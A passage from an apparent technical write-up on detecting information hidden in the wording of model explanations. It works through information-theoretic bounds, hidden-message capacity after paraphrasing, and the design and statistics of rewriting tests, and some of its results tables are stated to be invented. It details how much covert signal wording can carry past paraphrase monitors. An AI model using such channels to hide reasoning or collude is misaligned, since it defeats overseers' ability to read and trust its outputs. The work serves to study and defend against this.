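I(Z;Y|X) = I(M;Y|X) + I(Z;Y|X,M)

I(M;Y|X) is what the meaning reveals about the target, and I(Z;Y|X,M) is what the wording adds for a reader who already knows the meaning. The proof is to write out both parts:

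I(M;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,M)

I(Z;Y|X,M) = H(Y|X,M) − H(Y|X,M,Z)

Adding them cancels H(Y|X,M) and leaves H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,M,Z). Since the text already fixes the meaning, H(Y|X,M,Z) equals H(Y|X,Z), which gives the original quantity.

Mutual information is symmetrical, so the wording's part can also start from uncertainty about the text:

I(Z;Y|X,M) = H(Z|X,M) − H(Z|X,M,Y) ≤ H(Z|X,M)

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. H(Z|X,M) measures the writer's freedom of wording, which is how uncertain the exact words are once someone knows what the text says. The wording also can't reveal more about Y than H(Y|X,M), the uncertainty about Y that remains once the meaning is known.

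In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the financial facts predicted about 70% of the decisions, and the capitals in the headings revealed all of them. If half the applicants got a loan and the facts made each decision 70% certain, the facts carried 1 − h(0.7) = 0.12 bits per applicant, and the capitals added the other 0.88.

The split between meaning and wording depends on which texts count as having the same meaning. In a small example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), grouping answers to "What is the capital of France?" by meaning reduced the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33, so about two thirds of the uncertainty was in the phrasing. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) proves that the entropy of the meaning cannot exceed that of the text, but the gap depends on how broadly one defines synonyms. For example, anything "however" reveals belongs to I(M;Y|X) if the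 doubt it expresses is part of the meaning, but to the wording if the word is only a matter of style.

### What a rewrite has to destroy

Suppose a rewriter works only from the meaning and the question, and never sees the target. Call the rewrite R. It can't reveal more about the target than the meaning does, because everything it has learned from the text came through the meaning:

I(R;Y|X) ≤ I(M;Y|X)

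This is an application of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing a message can't add information about its source. Subtracting both sides from the information in the original text gives

I(Z;Y|X) − I(R;Y|X) ≥ I(Z;Y|X,M)

So the rewrite loses at least everything that only the wording carried, and more if it also drops some of the meaning. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses the same argument to work out what an ideal paraphrase removes from a message between two AI agents.

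*Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) points out that information carried by the choice of what to say survives any rewrite that preserves meaning.

In the loan example, a rewrite that depended only on the facts would lose at least 0.88 bits per applicant, and no reader could then get more than 70% of the decisions right. But with light paraphrases, the reader still got 100% right. The minimum loss did not apply because the paraphraser had copied the headings, so its output depended on the form of the original as well as the meaning.

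Copying only part of the wording can preserve most of a signal. Suppose the meaning of an explanation gives no information about a yes-or-no answer, but the writer signals the answer in each of five separate word choices. The rewriter copies each choice half the time and otherwise picks at random. Each word in the rewrite then indicates the right answer 75% of the time, and a reader who goes with the majority is right 90% of the time. A rewrite from the meaning alone would have left that reader guessing. Accuracy falls by only 10 points, from 100%, even though the whole signal was in the wording.

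### Why these limits don't apply to a real reader's gap

No reader can be more accurate with a text than an ideal reader. This limits A1, the accuracy on the original explanations, but not the rewriting gap, A1 − A2.

Maths problems show the difference most clearly. The answer follows from the question, so an ideal reader could work it out from the question alone, and H(Y|X) and every term in the split are zero. Yet reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points in Roger's experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reasoning added no information in Shannon's sense. It spelled out work the model couldn't do in one step. This benefit is usable information, which depends on the reader's abilities.

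The minimum loss from rewriting fails for the same reason. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* points out that the data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. For example, a paraphraser that spells out a skipped step could help the reader even while it removes a code, so the score might not fall at all.

A reader that never learned a code also loses nothing when a rewrite removes it, however many bits an ideal reader would lose.

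The gap can also be large when the writer has no choice of wording. A writer that always expresses the same meaning in the same words has H(Z|X,M) = 0, so its wording can't carry any extra information. But a reader may still depend on those words and do badly with different ones. Hong and Roth's fixed template for quoting influential sentences came close to this case because it left the writer almost no choice, yet fluent rewriting apparently removed most of its benefit.

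*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) applies the upper limit to single steps of reasoning. Once all the other steps are known, a step can't add more information about the final answer than its own entropy given the steps before it. A predictable step can still help a real model, so low entropy alone isn't a good reason to delete it. For example, filler numbers helped Claude Opus 4.5 with maths problems, even though a fixed row of them has no entropy.

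### How much freedom a writer has

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) uses the crudest limit on what a text can hold. A text of L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens can carry at most

L log₂ V

bits. With 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 3,300 bits. The figure is far too high for ordinary text, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including gibberish. It also counts the meaning along with the wording.

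The probabilities a model assigns to each next token give a more realistic figure. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) recorded these probabilities while small models wrote out their reasoning on maths problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output averaged 0.81 bits per token on the school problems in GSM8K and 0.65 bits on harder ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose model, averaged 0.13 bits on GSM8K, and the version trained to follow instructions averaged 0.38.

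These figures still combine meaning and wording. In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, Sivan and Tsodyks (2024) tried to separate the two for human speech. They took 20 transcripts of people describing dangerous or violent experiences and used Llama 3.1 to estimate how surprising each clause was. They then gave Llama a GPT-4 paraphrase of the whole story and measured the surprise again. Since the paraphrase had already conveyed the meaning, they attributed the remaining surprise to the wording. In one story, a boy scout gets cramp and starts yelling for help. The clause about yelling carried 25.2 bits, 14.0 of which remained after the paraphrase. On average, a clause of about 45 characters carried 40 bits, roughly half of them in the wording.

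Here is what these rates would allow in a text of 200 tokens, assuming about four characters per token for the spoken stories:

| What the estimate counts | Bits in 200 tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Any string from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens | 3,300 |
| Spoken stories, meaning and wording | 710 |
| Spoken stories, wording only | 360 |
| R1-trained model on GSM8K, meaning and wording | 160 |
| R1-trained model on harder maths, meaning and wording | 130 |
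| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, meaning and wording | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, meaning and wording | 26 |

Half a bit of free choice per token, or 100 bits in all, is a reasonable round figure for the wording alone. It may be too high for a model solving maths problems and is probably too low for people telling stories.

Nobody has a precise way to measure the wording's share in a model's reasoning. About 38% of the entropy that Papamichalis and Ruane found in the R1-trained model came from whether to write a connective or formatting token, such as "wait" or a line break, and which one. Counting only those choices as wording gives 50 to 60 bits in 200 tokens. But the choice of connective carried 1.16 bits of information about the next content token, so it isn't purely a matter of wording. And the other 62% must include many choices between synonyms, which are also wording.

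Sivan and Tsodyks's method errs in both directions. If the paraphrase doesn't fully convey the meaning, some of the meaning counts as wording. If it reuses words from the original, as it did with "boy scouts", the wording looks more predictable than it is. A few clauses came out with a negative amount of meaning. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) cautions more generally that an entropy computed with a language model depends on the model and isn't a direct measurement of the text's true entropy.

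A figure for one model is also weak evidence about another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures freedom of choice with a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Half a bit per token corresponds to a branching factor of about 1.4. Training a model to be a helpful assistant sharply reduces the branching factor, especially early in a response, and step-by-step reasoning extends the reduction to later parts.

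### How little information a decision needs

Suppose yes and no are equally likely, the meaning gives no clue, and a reader gets a share a of the answers right from the wording alone. Before the reader guesses, the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Once we know the guess, all that remains uncertain is whether it is right, which has an entropy of at most h(a). The wording must therefore have carried at least

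1 − h(a)

bits per question. This is the simplest case of Fano's inequality, which links a reader's error rate to the information it has.

| Accuracy from wording alone | Minimum information per question |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

These are minimums, reached when every answer comes with an equally weak hint. If the wording instead revealed one answer in five and nothing about the rest, the reader would also get 60% right, but the wording would carry an average of 0.2 bits per question.

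Either way, 100 bits is far more than enough. At half a bit per token, the free choice in about one token could raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. To rule out such a signal by capacity alone, an experimenter would have to show that the writer had less than 0.53 bits of freedom in wording the entire text. Very little ordinary writing would meet that limit. Even a strict template would exceed it if the writer could list five factors in any order, since the choice of order alone provides log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits.

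Capacity is more useful for ruling out long messages. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) argues that a model must start making errors when a task needs more information than its output can hold. By the same logic, a writer with 100 bits of freedom in its wording couldn't hide 50 unpredictable intermediate results between 1 and 1,000, which would need about 500 bits, but it could easily hide a calculation's final yes or no.

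### Hidden messages before and after paraphrasing

The capacity that matters for a rewriting test is whatever remains after the rewrite. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured this for six ways of hiding a message. They had language models answer general requests and algebra questions while hiding a random string of bits in each answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. If the string had n bits and the decoder recovered it perfectly in a share f of cases, they estimated the capacity as

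C = n − h(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1)

This is Fano's limit again, for a question with 2ⁿ equally likely answers. With n = 1, it reduces to 1 − h(f).

Before paraphrasing, some of the methods hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality, though the paper shows the exact amounts only in a chart. After paraphrasing, the capacity was nearly always below 2 bits per answer, and it exceeded 1 bit only for the methods that damaged the answers most. Answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 characters, so 2 bits per answer is between 1.5 and 2.7 bits per kilobyte. Roger and Greenblatt's headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte apparently rounds up the higher number. Ordinary answers from Llama 2 had a total entropy of more than 600 bits per kilobyte, so 3 bits is about half a per cent of that.

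They describe 3 bits per kilobyte as low enough to make encoded reasoning "mostly useless". That is reasonable if a model needs to hide a long calculation, particularly if someone paraphrases its reasoning several times along the way. But that rate is less reassuring for a single decision, because a text of 200 tokens (about 0.8 kilobytes) could still carry 2.4 bits, more than four times the 0.53 bits needed for 90% accuracy on a yes-or-no question.

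But an average of 2 bits could be nearly useless to a reader. Suppose a 30-bit message gets through intact in 8% of answers and is lost in the rest. The formula gives 2 bits, but a reader that needs one of those bits for a yes-or-no question would be right only 54% of the time, because it has to guess whenever the message is lost. A method that delivered 2 bits in every answer would let the same reader answer correctly every time.

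The limit also depends on the paraphraser seeing the question and keeping only what is relevant to it, and on an evaluator penalising answers that look suspicious. On general requests, paraphrasing lowered the quality score of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 8%, even when the answers hid nothing. Roger and Greenblatt wanted the paraphraser to be too weak to understand and preserve a hidden message, but a weak paraphraser may also be unable to replace an example or restructure a piece of code.

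Their figure is a limit only for the six methods they tried in 2023, and a better method could exceed it. The figure could also be too high for models of that time, because they designed the methods by hand and let them run programs that a model might not be able to carry out while writing. They warn that a model with much more training could find signals that people wouldn't think of, and these would be harder to remove if the writer and the paraphraser differed greatly in ability.

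Another experiment in the paper shows that a model has to learn to use the capacity of its wording. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views, which it had to infer from facts about the user's life. Without intermediate reasoning, its answers matched 54% of the time. When training also taught it to encode an intermediate result in its wording, the figure rose to 80%. Choosing the same phrases at random didn't help, so the gain came from the encoded information, not the extra text. But in two of the six training runs with this encoding, the model never learned to use it accurately, even though the wording had the same capacity.

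The descriptions of activations may also leave capacity unused. At half a bit per token, the wording of a 100-token description could carry 50 bits. But when Denamganaï had another model paraphrase such descriptions, the reconstruction usually hardly changed.

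## Designing a test with machine, canonical and human rewrites

The writer of almost any explanation can signal a yes or no through wording alone, so only an experiment can show whether a reader relies on such a signal. In the basic example, a reader gets 50% of questions right unaided, 80% with the original explanations and 74% with paraphrases. The 6-point drop with paraphrases could come from losing a signal in the wording, from unfamiliar phrasing or from lost content. To separate these causes, an experimenter needs two more kinds of rewrite and two more sets of explanations.

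### The arms of the experiment

Suppose the task is the heart-disease one, where the reader predicts whether another model will answer yes or no about a new patient. The experimenter deletes any sentence that states that answer, and never shows the answer to whoever does the rewriting. Here is an invented explanation in all its versions:

- Original: "Her age is the main concern. However, her cholesterol is normal, so the risk is moderate."
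- Machine paraphrase: "Age matters most here, but with normal cholesterol she faces a moderate risk."
- Canonical form: "Age: raises risk. Cholesterol: lowers risk."
- Human rewrite: "She's at some risk because of her age. Cholesterol is fine."

If the explaining model tends to write "however" in borderline cases, the paraphrase keeps most of that signal, because "but" marks the same contrast. The template removes the signal, along with the word "moderate". The human rewrite keeps a hint of the moderate risk but drops the contrast.

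The experimenter applies all three rewrites to three sets of explanations. The suspect set is the one under test.

The plain set must contain no hidden information. One way to make it is to reduce explanations to lists of claims and have a fresh model write prose from the lists alone. The new wording then can't reveal anything about the answer that isn't in the lists. Rewriting may remove less nuance from these explanations than from the suspect ones, which would make the noise floor look too low, so the plain set should match the suspect set as closely as possible in length and detail.

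The planted set is the positive control. The experimenter adds a known signal to the plain explanations, such as capitals in the headings, and trains a copy of the reader to use it. The signal should be right only some of the time. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the planted codes always gave the right decision, so the reader could succeed without learning from anything else. Planting signals of several strengths also helps show how small an effect the test can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this approach to test whether retraining has changed a model's behavior. Kaplan trains models on mixtures with increasing proportions of harmful advice, and also compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The equivalent here is to score the original explanations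 twice.

Each comparison answers a different question. The original against no explanation shows whether the text helps at all, and the original against a rewrite gives the rewriting gap. The same gap on the plain set is the noise floor. Subtracting it gives

excess gap = gap on suspect explanations − gap on plain explanations

The planted set measures the share r of a known signal that each rewriter removes. Dividing the excess gap by r estimates how much the wording contributes to the reader's accuracy. Roger used this formula to get his rough limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but he had to guess r.

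### An invented set of results

These accuracies are invented, apart from the 50%, 80% and 74% of the original example, which was itself hypothetical:

| What the reader receives | Suspect set | Plain set | Planted set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Original | 80% | 78% | 90% |
| Machine paraphrase | 74% | 75% | 83% |
| Canonical form | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Human rewrite | 68% | 73% | 76% |

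The planted signal raises accuracy from 78% to 90%, which is 12 points. After machine paraphrasing, explanations with the signal still score 8 points higher than those without it (83% against 75%), so the paraphraser removed only 4 of the 12 points. The same calculation for each rewriter gives:

| Rewrite | Gap, suspect set | Gap, plain set | Excess gap | Planted signal removed | Estimated contribution of wording |
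| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine paraphrase | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points | 4/12 | 9 points |
| Canonical form | 16 points | 8 points | 8 points | 11/12 | 8.7 points |
| Human rewrite | 12 points | 5 points | 7 points | 9/12 | 9.3 points |

So the wording contributes about 9 of the 30 points that the explanations add. Half of the 6-point gap came from harmless rewording, but the gap still understated the wording's contribution because the paraphraser had left most of the signal in place.

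Real results would rarely agree this well. The estimate assumes that the unknown signal is about as fragile as the planted one. This assumption is risky because the light paraphraser in the loan experiment removed one planted code completely and left another untouched. An experimenter should plant signals in the layout, the wording and the framing, and report r for each.

Differences between the rewriters' results can also be informative. If the human rewrites showed an excess gap of 7 points and the machine paraphrases showed none, the paraphraser would have preserved something that people left out, which is the pattern to expect from a feature people cannot see. If only the canonical form showed an excess gap, the reader was probably using a nuance that people noticed but the template could not express.

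### What machine paraphrases leave behind

A language model may write with the same cues that the model reader relies on, even if nobody intended it, and may keep them when it paraphrases. Some evidence comes from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models wrote a response. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the classifiers were right 97.8% of the time. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the responses, newly trained classifiers were right 91.4% of the time on paraphrases, 91.8% on Chinese translations and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries.

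Some of what survived was ordinary content that a faithful paraphrase should keep, such as the greater detail in ChatGPT's text than in Claude's. The result still shows that a competent paraphrase can leave a text's origin easy to recognise.

Whether a reader can use the information left after a rewrite depends on its training. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier on original passages about financial risk to identify which of seven models had written them. It was right 98.7% of the time on originals. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% on paraphrases and 29.0% on versions in the style of company filings, but only to 96.7% after translation into another language and back. Another classifier, whose training data included examples of the rewrites, scored over 99%. The rewrites therefore still contained much of the information, but in a form the original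 classifier couldn't use.

The same thing could happen in a rewriting test. A reader trained only on the original explanations may fail to detect a signal in the rewrites that a retrained reader could recover. Anthropic's students learned from paraphrases, so they are comparable to the retrained classifier, whereas a reader tested on paraphrases without further training is comparable to the first classifier. The two designs could therefore give different results for the same signal.

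A paraphraser also adds features of its own. According to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), after language models rewrote a text, classifiers were more likely to judge its author as open and agreeable, and less likely to judge them as extraverted. Even if a paraphraser makes the same change to every text, that change can make the texts unfamiliar to the reader.

Machine rewriting may help a model. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), language models edited human-written solutions. They were told to keep the text and only add to it, but the solutions got shorter on average. A model fine-tuned on the edited solutions did slightly better than one fine-tuned on the originals, perhaps because the structure had become more consistent. In a rewriting test, an improvement like this could hide a drop in performance caused by removing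 features that people cannot see.

For these reasons, the paraphraser should come from a different model family than the writer and reader, and a second paraphraser from a third family is worth the small extra cost.

### An audit of two paraphrasers

In Appendix A of their paper, Anwar and colleagues checked how much content their light and thorough paraphrasing instructions preserved. For every planted code, they used each instruction to generate one paraphrase of each of 1,000 held-out loan summaries. A model then compared 100 originals with their paraphrases for each combination of code and instruction, checking financial facts, employment details, and anything added or dropped.

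Under the thorough instruction, 68% to 84% of the adjacent word pairs in the paraphrases were new, compared with 27% to 54% under the light one. The thorough paraphrases also failed to preserve the content more often, especially for the code that used "employment" or "job", where only 76% kept it intact. The thorough paraphrases for that code were also the most heavily reworded, and were about a third longer than the originals.

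Many of the errors were small. "12 years" became "a decade and a half", "full-time" became "permanent", and "$11,457" became "more than $11,000". A person skimming the two versions could easily miss these. The judge might have missed some too, because it was the same base model that did the paraphrasing. Having people check even 100 pairs would show how far to trust the judge.

The effect on loan decisions is easier to see on summaries that contained no code:

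| Version | All decisions correct | Correct when the answer was "accept" | Correct when it was "reject" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Light paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Thorough paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The two instructions have nearly the same noise floor in overall accuracy, 2 points and 3 points. But the blurred details in the thorough paraphrases made the reader accept more applicants, which raised its accuracy on applications that should be accepted and lowered it on those that should be rejected. A rewriting test should therefore report accuracy separately for each correct answer. If the suspect set contained more rejections than the plain set, the same blurring would widen the suspect set's gap and could be mistaken for a hidden signal.

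### Canonical forms

In the heart-disease example, the template should list the factors in alphabetical order, so that the writer can't signal anything through their order either.

Such a strict form loses nuance, which shows in the invented results as an 8-point gap on explanations that hide nothing. Adding a slot for how confident the explanation sounds would recover some of the loss. It would also make explicit a cue the reader may have been picking up from words like "however", so comparing results with and without the slot shows how much that cue matters. The reader also needs some practice with the template, or it may do badly just because the format is new.

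A template preserves the explaining model's choice of what to mention. If the model brings up cholesterol only when it is about to answer yes, cholesterol will appear in the list only in those cases. Whoever fills in the template may make further choices, such as leaving out a factor that seems minor. Comparing the reader's accuracy on versions filled in by two different models gives an idea of how much these further choices matter.

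### Human rewrites

Having people rewrite the explanations themselves would give the best evidence about what they miss. No published study appears to have asked people to rewrite a model's explanations and then scored a model on both versions. In the closest study, *What if you said that differently?* (2023), people wrote over 1,000 comments on how to repair rationales that had led a model to wrong answers. GPT-3.5 then revised the rationales and answered from the revised versions. Because a model wrote the revisions, any cue that people overlooked could have survived. The revisions were also meant to correct the content rather than preserve it.

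Studies of other kinds of text suggest that human rewrites would have a higher noise floor. Srikanth and colleagues also collected 7,295 machine paraphrases of their reasoning problems. The human versions differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure, and scored lower on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. A small model, RoBERTa, was less consistent on the human paraphrases in three of the four datasets. The comparison favors the machines somewhat, since people had the whole problem to work from and the machine paraphrasers had only the sentence to rewrite. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2022) found a smaller difference in the same direction, with human paraphrases 76% similar to the originals and machine ones 79%.

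People also make mistakes when they rewrite. One of Srikanth's paraphrasers changed skateboarders adjusting their wheels to skateboarders waxing their boards, and another described someone too lazy to get up as too ill to get up. The researchers rejected both rewrites. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), raters judged how realistically statements followed from summaries of the originals. On a five-point scale, the originals averaged 3.56 and the human rewrites 3.15. Model rewrites also scored higher than human ones. The researchers then removed the worst human rewrites until the difference from the originals was no longer clear. In a rewriting test, anyone removing bad rewrites should do so before seeing the reader's answers, and should drop the same questions from every arm.

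A person who rewrites an explanation with the original in front of her may copy a phrase that carries the signal. Writing from memory prevents most copying but loses more detail. The plain set accounts for what she usually leaves out, but it can't show whether she missed a particular cue or noticed it and thought it unimportant. It would help to ask her afterwards, for instance, whether the explanation sounded unsure.

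The time needed for human rewriting limits the size of this arm. At five minutes per explanation, rewriting 2,000 from each of the three sets would take 500 hours, while rewriting 500 from each would take 125 hours.

### How many questions the test needs

The reader should answer the same questions with the original and the rewrite, because some questions are hard whichever version it sees. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and working out the standard error from those differences. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the gap is again b − c, the share that go from right to wrong after rewriting minus the share that go the other way. With n questions,

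standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose 10% of answers change between right and wrong and the true gap is 2 points, so b is 6% and c is 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,950

or about 2,000 questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A 5-point gap would need only about 300 questions, and a 1-point gap about 7,800. Without pairing, comparing 80% with 78% on two different sets of questions would take about 6,500 questions in each.

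Testing the excess gap takes more questions, because both gaps are uncertain. If the suspect and plain sets use different questions, detecting a 2-point excess takes about 3,900 questions in each. In the invented results, suppose each set has 2,000 questions and machine paraphrasing changes 14% of answers on the suspect set and 10% on the plain set. The 95% interval for the machine paraphraser's excess gap of 3 points then runs from about 0.9 to 5.1. Dividing by r = 1/3 gives a contribution from wording of between 3 and 15 points, even before allowing for uncertainty in r. If the canonical form changes 24% of answers on the suspect set and 16% on the plain set, it gives a narrower range of about 6 to 12 points, because it removes nearly all of the planted signal, even though it changes more answers.

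An experimenter can also reduce the noise from randomness in the reader's answers. Miller suggests scoring the probability the reader gives to the right answer, instead of sampling one answer, when the answer is a single yes or no and the reader doesn't reason first. In an example where the reader's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, this cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds. If the reader has to reason, sampling several answers to each question gives part of this reduction.

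Using three rewriters creates three chances of a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison made, including any the experimenter might not want to report.

### Several rewrites of each explanation

A single paraphrase may happen to drop an important detail, so it helps to have several and average the results. But six paraphrases of one explanation are not as good as six questions. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question and counts them as a single unit in the statistics. If K is the number of rewrites and ρ is the correlation between their results on the same question, then the number of truly independent results is about

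number of questions × K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 questions, six rewrites and ρ = 0.5, the 6,000 comparisons give as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of rewrites would raise that only to 2,000. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each task 13 times, and the divisor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, 13 runs give little more information than one.

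Treating related answers as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. The same concern applies to Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6, because each student's 480 attempts covered only 30 competition questions.

The original explanation also needs several sampled answers, because one unlucky answer would affect all six comparisons. Extra rewrites don't correct a fault that the paraphraser repeats every time, such as replacing exact figures with vague ones. Detecting such a fault requires a different rewriter or the plain set.

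### Claiming that there is no gap

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* describes a 27.6-point effect of wording on one model, which the experiment could neither confirm nor rule out. Armstrong found almost no difference between two ways of choosing training data, but the interval included differences of roughly one point in either direction on the scale used, so the paper explicitly doesn't claim the two are equivalent.

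To claim that there is no gap large enough to matter, the experimenter has to decide, before seeing the results, on a margin: the smallest gap that would matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin in both directions, the data support the claim at the 5% level. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

If the margin is 2 points, the observed gap is 0.5 points and 10% of answers change, then with 2,000 questions the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7 points, which is inside the margin. With 500 questions, it runs from −1.8 to 2.8 points, which extends beyond the margin. Neither gap is statistically significant, but only the larger experiment supports a claim of no gap. The test needs about 2,100 questions to have an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero.

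Harmless rewording alone can produce a gap of 2 or 3 points, so it makes more sense to apply the margin to the excess gap, which takes about 4,300 questions in each set. The size of the signal that the margin excludes depends on how much of the signal the rewriter removes. The invented template removes 11/12 of it, so an excess gap below 2 points would mean that the wording contributes no more than about 2.2 points. The invented paraphraser removes only a third, so with the same excess gap the wording could still contribute up to 6 points.
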